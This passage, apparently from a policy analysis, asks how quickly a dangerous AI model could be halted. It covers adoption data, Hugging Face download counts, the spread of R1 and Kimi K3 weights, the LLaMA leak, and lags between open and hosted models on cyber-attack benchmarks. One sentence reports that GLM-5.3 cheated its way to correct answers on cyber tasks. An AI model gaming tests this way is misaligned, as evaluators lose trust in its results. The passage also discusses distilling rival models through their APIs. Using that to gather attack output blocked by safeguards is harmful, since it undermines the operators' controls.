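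Large companies say they are moving faster. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more said they were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At that rate the share would double in about 21 months, close to the pace of first adoption in the Census data.

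The consultancy's online survey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The 40 per cent figure comes from 595 respondents at large organisations. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain a 13-point rise, but respondents may be unusually interested in AI, and some managers may describe as "scaling" what others would call a trial. Even in IT, where agents were most common, only 12 per cent of all respondents reported scaling them.

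### Why the logs and the surveys disagree

The Census Bureau counts a firm as an AI user once it starts using AI, and later changes of model don't affect the count. Vantage and OpenRouter record those changes, but their data mostly cover firms that already use AI. A company that spent 2024 getting its first AI system approved and then ran four different models in it by the end of 2026 would appear in the Census figures as one adoption.

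Upgrades by existing customers account for most of a new model's early business use. Between November 2025 and July 2026, the share of firms using AI in the Census survey rose by about half a percentage point a month, from roughly 20 per cent. That means about 25 firms started using AI each month for every 1,000 already using it, ignoring any that stopped. If only a tenth of the existing firms moved to a new model in its first month, they would outnumber the newcomers four to one. Newcomers also tend to start with small trials, so the gap in use would be wider.

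Menlo Ventures (2025) estimated in December that companies had spent $37 billion on generative AI that year, 3.2 times as much as in 2024. The share of Ramp's customers paying for AI rose much less in the year to March 2026, from 35 to 50.4 per cent, so heavier use must have contributed more to the growth in spending than new adoption did. Spending growth had slowed by October 2026. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that AI spending had risen just 1.65 per cent in a month. Even when the market is hardly growing, a new model can take a large share of it if existing customers switch.

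About 1 per cent of the more than 85,000 businesses in Ramp's sample provide 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from the sample, according to Inc. Russia (2026). That is roughly 850 firms, many of them in technology or finance. In October the typical firm in this group spent about $10,200 per employee on AI, while the median across the whole sample was about $16. Engineering departments accounted for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a purpose.

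When those 850 or so firms upgrade, most of the spending in the sample moves to the new model, even if the other 84,000 firms do nothing. The 850 probably also have staff who can reverse the change quickly. In a halt, an operator could reach the customers behind most of its business revenue with a few hundred phone calls. The remaining customers would be harder to help, because many of them have no engineers who know which model their software uses. That group may be growing, since customer support's share of AI spending on Ramp rose from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent in October. When a support system fails, it also affects people who never chose to use AI.

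Usage logs matter most for a halt in the first weeks after a model's release, when they show how much the model is being used and how many firms could still return to their previous one. The Census survey measures how much the economy relies on AI overall, which matters if an authority halts every model of a certain ability at once, because firms would then have no similar model to switch to.

### The argument that organisations absorb AI slowly

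Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy slowly. In a passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they expect its transformative effects to take "decades". If they are right, an authority might seem to have plenty of time to halt a dangerous model.

*AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages that forecasts often run together. A new method, such as the language model, comes first, followed by products built on it, such as a code editor with AI. Early users then find uses for the products, and finally organisations and habits adapt. Each stage has its own delays. A model may do well in tests without being useful in a product, and a useful product doesn't by itself change who does which job. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of factory owners, who gained little from electric motors until they had rebuilt their plants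 around them.

Business surveys suggest that many firms use AI in only a few parts of their work. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57 per cent of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions. Among the general population, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI had reached nearly 53 per cent of people within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet had spread. Trying a chatbot requires only a phone and a few minutes, whereas a personal computer in the 1980s cost a family a good part of a month's income. The first finding measures how broadly firms use AI and the second how many people use it, but neither shows how much work people have reorganised around it.

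An advocate of quick halts can accept all of this and reply that it concerns economic effects, while a halt concerns access to a particular model. A customer who wants help with a cyberattack doesn't have to wait for a business to integrate the model. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the same distinction. According to daily.dev's summary of a later guide to their argument, they hold that people get access to AI tools instantly but that real integration takes time.

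The slow-diffusion argument is stronger for harms that require an organisation to hand over responsibility to a model. A bank won't let a model approve large loans in the week it comes out, so a fault that only appears in such work will take time to cause damage. But the delay is shorter once the bank has built a system for an earlier model. The bank may have spent two years deciding how far to trust AI. If it let the old model approve loans up to a certain size, a programmer can give the new one the same authority in an afternoon by changing the model name in the code, unless the bank repeats its checks.

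When firms are slow to adapt to a new model, a halt also causes little disruption for longer. Like ChatGPT's users just after an upgrade, most firms can go back to the previous model with little loss until they have reorganised work around the new one, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument suggests that this usually takes longer than the upgrade. Customers like OpenRouter's loyal early users are an exception, because they adopted the model when nothing else could do the job. The argument therefore gives an authority some reason to expect that a halt will cause little disruption for months, but no reason to expect that harm will take that long to occur.

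## Repository records: downloads and derivatives of open-weight models

OpenRouter and Ramp cannot track open-weight models that firms run on their own machines. The closest record of these copies comes from public repositories, mainly Hugging Face, which had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). Downloads matter more for a halt than user counts, because each one may leave a copy that no order can reach. But Hugging Face counts requests for files, and many of these create no new copy.

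### What Hugging Face counts

A model's page on Hugging Face holds the weights, usually split across several large files, and some small text files. One of these, config.json, tells software how the model is built. To measure downloads, Hugging Face counts requests for one chosen file, by default config.json, according to its *Models Download Stats*. Counting every file would make a model split into 100 files look a hundred times as popular as a model in one file.

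Any request for that file counts as a download, including HEAD requests, which retrieve details such as the file's size but not the file itself. Programs often send HEAD requests to check whether they already have the latest version, so a recorded download may involve no copying of weights.

Hugging Face counts downloads differently for GGUF, a format that people mostly use to run quantized models on their own computers. It counts every GGUF file, each of which normally contains a complete model. Uploaders often offer the same model at a dozen levels of precision, so somebody who clones the repository adds a dozen downloads. Hugging Face believes that most people take only one file.

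The public figures also don't show how many people the requests come from. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* states that the figures are "not deduplicated by user", so a company that starts a model on 50 fresh machines every morning could add 50 downloads a day. In a forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users describe lifetime totals that fell from one day to the next, and one reply advises treating the falls as revisions.

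An uploader links a derivative to its parent by naming the parent in a field called base_model. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, the uploader can also specify how the two are related; otherwise, Hugging Face infers it. The four kinds of relationship have different implications for a halt.

| Type | What the uploader publishes | What it means for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy | The parent's weights at lower precision | Much the same model, on cheaper hardware |
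| Fine-tune | A full set of weights, changed by further training | A complete model, possibly with its safety training removed |
| Adapter | A small file of changes | Useless to anyone who doesn't also have the parent's weights |
| Merge | Weights combined from two or more models | A complete model with several parents |

Uploaders don't have to fill in the field that names a model's parent. Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer*, a tool for tracing models' ancestry, found a named parent for only 38 per cent of about 887,000 models. Many of the others are originals, but some are derivatives whose uploaders left the field empty. People who re-upload a banned model under a bland name, as the Civitai users did, have good reason to do this.

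### DeepSeek R1's first two weeks

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 with seven related models. One was an experimental version called R1-Zero, and the other six were distilled models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on R1's answers. Quantized, or compressed, copies appeared almost at once. On release day, Willison tried an 8.5-gigabyte copy of one of the distilled models that another company had already compressed.

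Florent Daudens, a Hugging Face employee who posts there as fdaudens, counted 540,000 downloads of the eight originals after seven days, and 2.5 million downloads of more than 550 derivatives. He updated the figures on each of the next two days and on 2 February. In the two middle rows below, the figure for the originals is his total minus the derivatives' downloads.

| Time | Downloads of the originals | Number of derivatives | Downloads of derivatives |
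|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days after release | 540,000 | over 550 | 2.5 million |
| About 28 January | about 800,000 | over 600 | 3.2 million |
| About 29 January | about 1 million | 700 | 4 million |
| 2 February | 2 million | over 800 | over 6 million |

Total downloads grew by about 30 per cent in one day after the first week. At that rate they would double in under three days. Over the four days to 2 February, growth slowed to about 12 per cent a day, a doubling time of six days. New derivatives also slowed, from almost 80 a day in the first week to about 40 a day in the second.

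Daudens stressed that derivatives had nearly five times as many downloads as the originals. Part of that ratio is probably due to Hugging Face counting GGUF files one by one, since much of the early work was quantization. One quantized copy, by the user bartowski, had a million downloads, 40 per cent of the total for derivatives.

That copy was a compressed version of the 32-billion-parameter distilled model, which DeepSeek built on Qwen. It contains none of R1's weights. Anyone ordering a halt to "R1" would have to specify whether the order covered such models. An authority worried about something only the full R1 could do could ignore a large part of these downloads. But if it feared that R1 had passed a dangerous skill to small models, the distilled versions would be the bigger problem, since many more people can run them.

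If only one in a hundred of the first-week downloads of the original models produced a complete copy that somebody kept, there would still be 5,400 copies of R1 and its distilled versions, not counting derivatives.

TechRadar's *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Nvidia, AWS, and Github* gave a much higher number at about the same time, 3,374 "DeepSeek-based models" on Hugging Face, without explaining how it counted them. DeepSeek had been publishing models for more than a year before R1, including several for programming and mathematics. TechRadar's figure looks like the result of searching Hugging Face for "DeepSeek", which would also return those models and their derivatives. Anyone who took it as the number of models built from R1 would think R1 had spread about four times as fast as Daudens found.

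Companies were just as quick to host R1. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for programmers, reported that several had put it into commercial use within days. The search company Perplexity gave its paying users 500 R1 searches a day. TechRadar lists Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that soon offered the model. Within two weeks, an authority trying to halt R1 would have had to serve orders on many companies instead of one.

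### The first three months of other releases

Other open-weight models have spread at very different speeds. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) recorded downloads of recent models at fixed times after release, adding together downloads of the different formats in which each developer published a model.

| Model | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | 429,000 | 2.7 million | 10.3 million |
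| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 362,000 | 4.4 million | 8.1 million |
| Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | 258,000 | 2.2 million | 6.4 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 100,000 | 1.4 million | 10.4 million |
| MiniMax M2.1 (MiniMax) | 93,000 | 246,000 | 372,000 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 25,000 | 114,000 | 648,000 |

For every model here except MiniMax M2.1, less than 5 per cent of the first 90 days' downloads came in the first week. This is some of the best evidence that a quick halt can work, because taking down the developer's page after a week would prevent most of the downloads that page would have had over three months. However, many of the later downloads are repeat requests from the same machines, and some people would get the model from a derivative's page instead. Most of the people who go on to host a model or publish derivatives also probably download it in its first days.

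Downloads don't always peak at launch. People downloaded gpt-oss-120b about 61,000 times a day in its first week and about 124,000 times a day between its 90th and 180th days.

First-week downloads are a poor guide to a model's downloads after three months. Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.1 had nearly equal downloads at first, but after 90 days Kimi had 28 times as many. Lambert and Brand try to make launches comparable with the Relative Adoption Metric, which divides a model's downloads by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. On this measure, Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after 90 days, while MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.2 to 0.8. An authority that used first-week downloads to decide which models needed urgent attention would have ranked the two about equally, or put MiniMax first if it used the metric.

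DeepSeek V3.2 had the slowest start in the table, yet by 23 May 2026 it had 16 million downloads, the fourth most among the largest models. Either it became popular late or some widely used software began to request it automatically, and the two can't be told apart from download counts.

Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, is harder to compare because good download figures for its first weeks are lacking. Hugging Face shows only running totals, and few outsiders were saving them daily in early 2024. By May 2026, the basic 8-billion-parameter model and the version trained to follow instructions had about 42 million downloads each.

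### Forecasting growth from the first weeks

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, tried to predict how far a model would spread from its early growth. They borrowed a formula that other researchers had developed for the number of times scientists cite a paper:

$$N(t) = m\left[\exp(\lambda\,\Phi(x)) - 1\right], \qquad x = \frac{\ln t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

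Here $N(t)$ is the number of fine-tunes that people have published from a model by $t$ months after its release. The constant $m$ sets the scale, and Bhandari and colleagues fix it at 1. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. The other three symbols are parameters that they estimate separately for each model:

- $\lambda$, relative fitness, is the model's appeal compared with others. As $t$ grows without limit, $\Phi$ approaches 1 and the total approaches $m(e^{\lambda} - 1)$.
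- $\mu$, immediacy, sets the timing. $\Phi$ reaches one half when $t = e^{\mu}$ months, so a higher value means that growth comes later.
- $\sigma$, longevity, determines how drawn out the growth is. A low value squeezes it into a short burst, and a high value stretches it over years.

For the basic 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, they estimate $\lambda = 15.24$, $\mu$ almost exactly 0 and $\sigma = 11.56$. After one month, $\ln t$ is 0 and $\Phi$ is one half, so the formula gives $e^{7.62} - 1$, or about 2,040 fine-tunes. After twelve months it gives about 7,500. On this curve, more than a quarter of the first year's fine-tunes came in the first month.

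The parameters are harder to take literally. With $\lambda = 15.24$, Llama 3 would eventually have about 4.2 million fine-tunes, twice the number of public models of all kinds on Hugging Face in 2025. The curve approaches that total so slowly that the total hardly affects the first few years, but this $\lambda$ is not a realistic estimate of the model's eventual popularity. Bhandari and colleagues report that the formula describes most models reasonably well. Yet in their table of the 50 models with the most fine-tunes, the fit failed outright for ten, including both 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. Another ten have a $\lambda$ above 30,000, which implies an impossible final total.

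They also applied the formula to downloads. From 20 days of data on R1, they expected the model to reach 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days of release, or by early April 2025. Lambert and Brand counted 24.8 million on 23 May 2026, sixteen months after release, which is less than a fiftieth of the forecast. Different ways of counting can't explain a gap this large, since all of DeepSeek's models together had only 128 million downloads by January 2026.

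There were reasons to doubt the forecast. The roughly 1,500 language models that Lambert and Brand track had 339 million downloads in total by March 2025, and the forecast gave R1 alone almost four times as many by April. Bhandari and colleagues themselves note that the formula doesn't fit download data well for other models, partly because their records begin in September 2024, after many of those models came out.

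The formula makes such errors likely because the predicted total is an exponential, so a modest error in the exponent produces a very large error in the total. An exponent of 21 gives 1.3 billion downloads, while an exponent of 17 gives about 24 million. Twenty days of data from the height of the publicity around R1 were not enough to tell these apart. The same caution applies to any argument for an urgent halt that projects the growth rate of a model's first weeks over the following months.

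### Scale and concentration

Lambert and Brand put total downloads of the open-weight models they track at 2.04 billion by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because they removed unusual spikes from the data up to July 2025 but not from later data.

Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion of these downloads and American models for 723 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million. Qwen also accounted for 69 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026. An American or European authority trying to halt a Chinese model might have little power over its developer, and would then have to act through Hugging Face and the hosting companies.

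About three-quarters of downloads are of small models, those with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which can run on a good personal computer. A 2-billion-parameter Qwen model had 207 million downloads by May 2026, eight times as many as R1, the most downloaded of the very large models. Authorities are more likely to want to halt a very large model than a small one, so total downloads across all models overstate how many copies they would have to deal with in a typical halt.

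Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) had better data for *Economies of Open Intelligence*. Several of them work at Hugging Face, and they used its internal logs to count each user at most once a day for each model. Their study covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. The 200 most downloaded models from each week, 2,875 different models in total, made up 49.6 per cent of all downloads. Hugging Face's 2026 overview gives the same percentage for just 200 models, probably a misreading of this method.

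Bhandari and colleagues found far stronger concentration in the public counts, where 249 of about 714,000 models accounted for 80 per cent of downloads. The two studies chose their models differently, but automated requests probably explain some of the gap, since software tends to fetch the same few popular models repeatedly.

Concentration makes it easier to stop new downloads. If Hugging Face removed a model and its main derivatives, most people who wanted the model would at least have to look elsewhere. But an order that binds only the developer would leave up the pages of intermediaries. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing group of these, which compress and repackage other developers' models. Three of them, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, had over 22 per cent of recent downloads.

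### Where downloads and use part ways

Some models have many downloads but hardly any users. Longpre and colleagues cite OPT-125M, a small and long-outdated model from Meta. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads it automatically whenever vLLM's developers test their code. To exclude this kind of traffic, the researchers limit many of their comparisons to downloads made within a year of a model's creation.

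Other models have many users and few downloads. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January it handled 27 per cent of the open-model tokens in the OpenRouter data that Lambert and Brand use. They found no comparable rise in its downloads from Hugging Face. A hosting company can download the weights once and then serve thousands of customers, so use can grow without a matching rise in downloads. Such use is easy to halt if an order binds the host.

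Download counts can also understate use, because many people can share one downloaded copy. Unity's *DeepSeek* page shows that Unity, a computing cluster for university researchers, downloaded R1, models distilled from it and several older DeepSeek models on 10 February 2025 and put them in a shared folder. Researchers there can run the models without downloading them again, so Hugging Face has no record of how many do. A criminal group could share copies just as easily on a hard drive, and Hugging Face would have no record of that either.

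Mirrors (other sites that offer the same files) add more copies. Lambert and Brand say their counts miss one of these, the Chinese repository ModelScope. Tunguz found that R1 had the most daily downloads on Ollama, a program that runs models on personal computers and has its own model library.

Lambert and Brand argue that Hugging Face's counts are still informative, because the counts correlate strongly with all the other usage data they could find. That makes them good enough for comparing the popularity of Qwen and Llama, but they don't show how many separate copies exist or who has them, which an authority would need to know for a halt.

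### Kimi K3: hosted for eleven days, then published

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July, according to hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026). In the meantime, customers could use K3 through Moonshot's API. Hours before the deadline, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) page on Hugging Face still showed a countdown, and 1,821 users had asked to be emailed when the files appeared.

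Moonshot released the Kimi K3 weights on 27 July, as promised (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). It also published parts of the software it uses to run the model efficiently (The Decoder, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*). This makes it easier for others to host the model.

No reliable counts of K3's downloads and derivatives since then are available. Kimi K2.5 was downloaded 100,000 times in a week and 10.4 million times in 90 days, which gives a rough idea of the interest in Moonshot's models, but K3 is much larger and fewer people can use it. Its files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Digital Trends expected cloud providers and large companies to be the first to offer it at scale, because running it takes a server with many processors (*China’s Moonshot just handed developers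 a near-frontier AI model to download*). Quantization can't shrink K3 as much as it did earlier models, because Moonshot already stores the weights at about four bits per number.

For eleven days K3 was available only as a hosted model, and Moonshot could have switched it off for everyone or decided not to publish the weights. It lost both options when it published the weights on 27 July. Copying the 1.56 terabytes takes about three and a half hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so the first complete copies outside Moonshot's control probably existed by that afternoon.

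Within hours of publication, it was too late for a halt to prevent misuse by one capable group. A halt may have remained useful for much longer against everyday harm to ordinary users, since most people would use such a large model through a hosting company. But an order would have to bind enough of those companies, and it may not reach Moonshot's own service in China.

### Why deleting a repository recalls nothing

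Deleting a repository stops new downloads from that page. It also breaks software that fetches the files every time it starts, unless that software has kept a local copy. Machines that already have the weights are unaffected, and their owners can upload the weights again somewhere else.

Tracing the copies is also difficult. Hugging Face offers large publishers detailed logs of requests for their models, but *Publisher Analytics* explains that these replace each user's identity with a code the publisher can't reverse. Some developers use gated repositories, where people must accept conditions or provide information about themselves before downloading. This gives the developer a list of people who requested the weights, but the list doesn't show who later received copies from them.

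Meta had such a list when LLaMA, the first model in its Llama family, leaked. It began releasing the weights in late February 2023, only to researchers whose applications it had approved. About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it on to others, so there was no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests for some of the copies, but people kept sharing the files, and within weeks programmers were running the smallest version on ordinary laptops. Hugging Face's download counts don't include the copies made through BitTorrent.

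## Capability tests: how soon other models can do the same

Even if Meta had deleted every leaked copy of LLaMA, anyone who wanted a similar model would only have had to wait for another developer to publish one. A halt therefore has a second time limit, separate from the spread of copies. Even if it removes every copy of a dangerous model, it stops denying people the dangerous capability once another available model can do the same thing.

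Capability lag is the time between one model reaching a level of performance and another group of models reaching it. Researchers mostly measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. This comparison matters most for a halt because no order can withdraw an open-weight substitute once people have copied it.

### Matching scores to dates

The usual method compares release dates. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI*, writes it as a subtraction:

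$$\text{lag} = D - T$$

Here $D$ is an open-weight model's release date, and $T$ is the earliest date a hosted model with at least the same score was available.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. That is between GPT-5.1, released on 13 November 2025, which scores 149.7, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five days later, which scores 153.5. K2.6 was therefore about five months behind.

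That figure is imprecise because Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of the range, K2.6 would match hosted models from August 2025, more than eight months earlier. At the top, it would beat nearly every hosted model then on sale. Some of this uncertainty probably affects all the models alike, which makes comparisons between them more reliable, but a lag calculated for a single model could still easily be wrong by a couple of months.

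Another problem is that the method gives the age of the hosted models that a new open-weight model has already matched, while an authority that wants to halt today's best hosted model needs to know when open-weight models will match it. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on another general index, the same as GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, the best hosted model, scored 60. Nobody could yet measure how long open-weight models would take to reach 60, so 3.4 months was at best a rough guide.

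### Estimates from two to eight months

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the state of the art by three months on average since January 2023. Its next estimate, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), covered the period from January 2026.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*. It put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro at 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for 2025 models in AISI's internal tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same two models on a wider range of subjects, in a 2026 evaluation of V4-Pro and in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind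 on cyber* added an estimate for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August.

| Open-weight model | What the testers measured | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Best available, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average | Edwards and Emberson |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | about 2 months | CAISI |
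| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Five fields, including non-public tests | about 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated cyberattacks | just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | about 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

AISI's 70 short tasks each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. In the long tests, a model has to break into a simulated network step by step without help. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that the cyber results are not evidence about other capabilities. They also don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps of April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appeared. Lags outside cyber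 have varied too. On a visual reasoning test using photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled, open-weight models were about seven months behind, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

Epoch's four-month average lag may be too low. It corresponds to a gap of 8 ECI points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. According to Epoch AI, the leading models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months. One likely reason for the mismatch is that a new model's lag is shortest on the day it comes out. Kimi K2.6's score stayed the same while hosted models improved, so by the end of May it was at a level they had reached more than six months earlier.

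### Average scores and the hardest tasks

A lag of a few months sounds like a small disadvantage on every task, but it can mean near-equality on easy tasks and almost no success on hard ones. CAISI's scoring method shows why. It borrows a technique from exam marking, in which each model has a single ability score, $\theta$, and each question a difficulty score, $\delta$. The chance that the model answers correctly is

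$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of answering any given question correctly were about 14 times as high. If GPT-5.5 has a 99 per cent chance of answering an easy question, V4-Pro's predicted chance is 88 per cent. On a harder question where GPT-5.5 has a 50 per cent chance, V4-Pro's predicted chance is less than 7 per cent.

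Kimi K3's results had the same pattern. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of it on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2 at step 11 but far behind the leading American models at 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable hosted models did so six and seven times.

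ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether models can build working attacks on 41 real flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, with partial credit for progress. K3 scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 on none.

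These tests were preliminary, and zero successes out of 41 doesn't prove inability. A model that succeeded 3 per cent of the time would fail on all 41 more than a quarter of the time. Completing one network attack in ten may also be enough for an attacker who can afford to keep trying. At that rate, 20 independent attempts give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. AISI put the cost of a run of this length at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. The simulation has no defenders, though, and on a real network they might notice the failed attempts.

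The gap on the hardest exploits narrowed soon afterwards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, September 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. An open-weight model therefore nearly matched Mythos Preview on this test about four months after Anthropic announced it in April.

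Anthropic competes with Z.ai and may benefit if governments restrict open-weight models, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The best hosted models of July were probably still well ahead of GLM-5.3, since they had achieved code execution on about half the flaws, although the test settings may have differed. If Barry's lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 is counted back from its August release, the model's average cyber ability matched that of hosted models released before Mythos Preview. An average can therefore overstate or understate the lag on a particular dangerous task.

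### Why a measured lag can be too short

Developers choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4-Pro looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and found V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The gap was widest on tests whose questions were not public. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44 per cent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, they were one point apart. Developers can train a model on public questions, either deliberately or because the questions appear in text collected from the web, and the model then answers them correctly without having the general ability. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis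 of both kinds of test, concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. If that held for Epoch's four-month average, the real gap would be closer to eight months, although Epoch's index, ECI, may already include some private tests.

Models can also get correct answers by breaking the rules of a test. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GLM-5.3 had cheated on some of its cyber tasks. Hosted models can cheat too, so cheating shortens the measured lag only if open-weight models do it more often or testers catch them less often.

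A model can match another's test scores and still be less useful at work. DeepSeek R1 was weaker in practice than its scores and download counts had suggested. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up*, go too far in saying that nobody used it for economically valuable work, since Perplexity built it into a paid product within days. They say that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the programming tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

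Epoch's comparisons also omit models that developers have built but not released, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *What Epoch AI's 4-Month Capability Gap Means*. The omission makes the gap between developers look too small, but it matters less for a halt on a released model, because the authority only needs to know when others will match that model.

A few errors instead make open-weight models look less capable than they are. Some companies that host these models run them badly, which lowers the models' scores. AISI says it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it didn't tune its tests to get the best out of them.

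### What shortens the lag

Llama 3 405B matched GPT-4's ability more than a year after GPT-4's release, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*, which uses a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML. OpenAI released its first "reasoning" model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, followed only four months later.

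A developer can catch up faster by training on a rival's outputs, a technique called distillation. The developer sends many questions to a stronger model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek made the distilled versions of R1 this way. A competitor can do the same through a hosted model's API without access to the weights, unless the operator notices and blocks its accounts.

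The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse on exploits than the leading American models. This is plausible, because a distilled model learns mainly from the answers its developer has collected. Public versions of American models have safeguards against cyber misuse, so competitors would struggle to collect complete attacks from them. Nobody has established how much distillation contributed to K3 or GLM-5.3. A quick halt might lengthen the lag a little by giving competitors less time to collect answers, but they would keep the answers they had already saved.

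Published research also helps followers skip approaches that others have found not to work. DeepSeek published its method for R1 along with the weights, and an Epoch newsletter listed in *Open-weight models* describes R1 as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Experience may matter just as much. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's results is that the company, which has developed its GLM models since 2021, is very good at its work.

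Catching up also takes much less computing power than leading. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5. OpenAI used perhaps 11 times as many for GPT-5, although Epoch labels that estimate speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on ECI, close to GPT-5's 150. GPT-4 scored only 126, though its training took more than three times as much computation as K2.5's. A follower with a modest budget can therefore reach last year's best performance, so an authority can't count on training costs to keep a capability rare for long.

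### How much time a halt buys

When a hosted model is halted, the first substitutes usually come from other developers of hosted models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and their ECI scores are less than a point apart. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came two weeks later and scored slightly higher than both. If an authority had halted only one of the three, customers could have found the same general ability elsewhere within days. Anthropic made a similar argument about Fable 5, claiming that weaker models could already do what had worried the US government.

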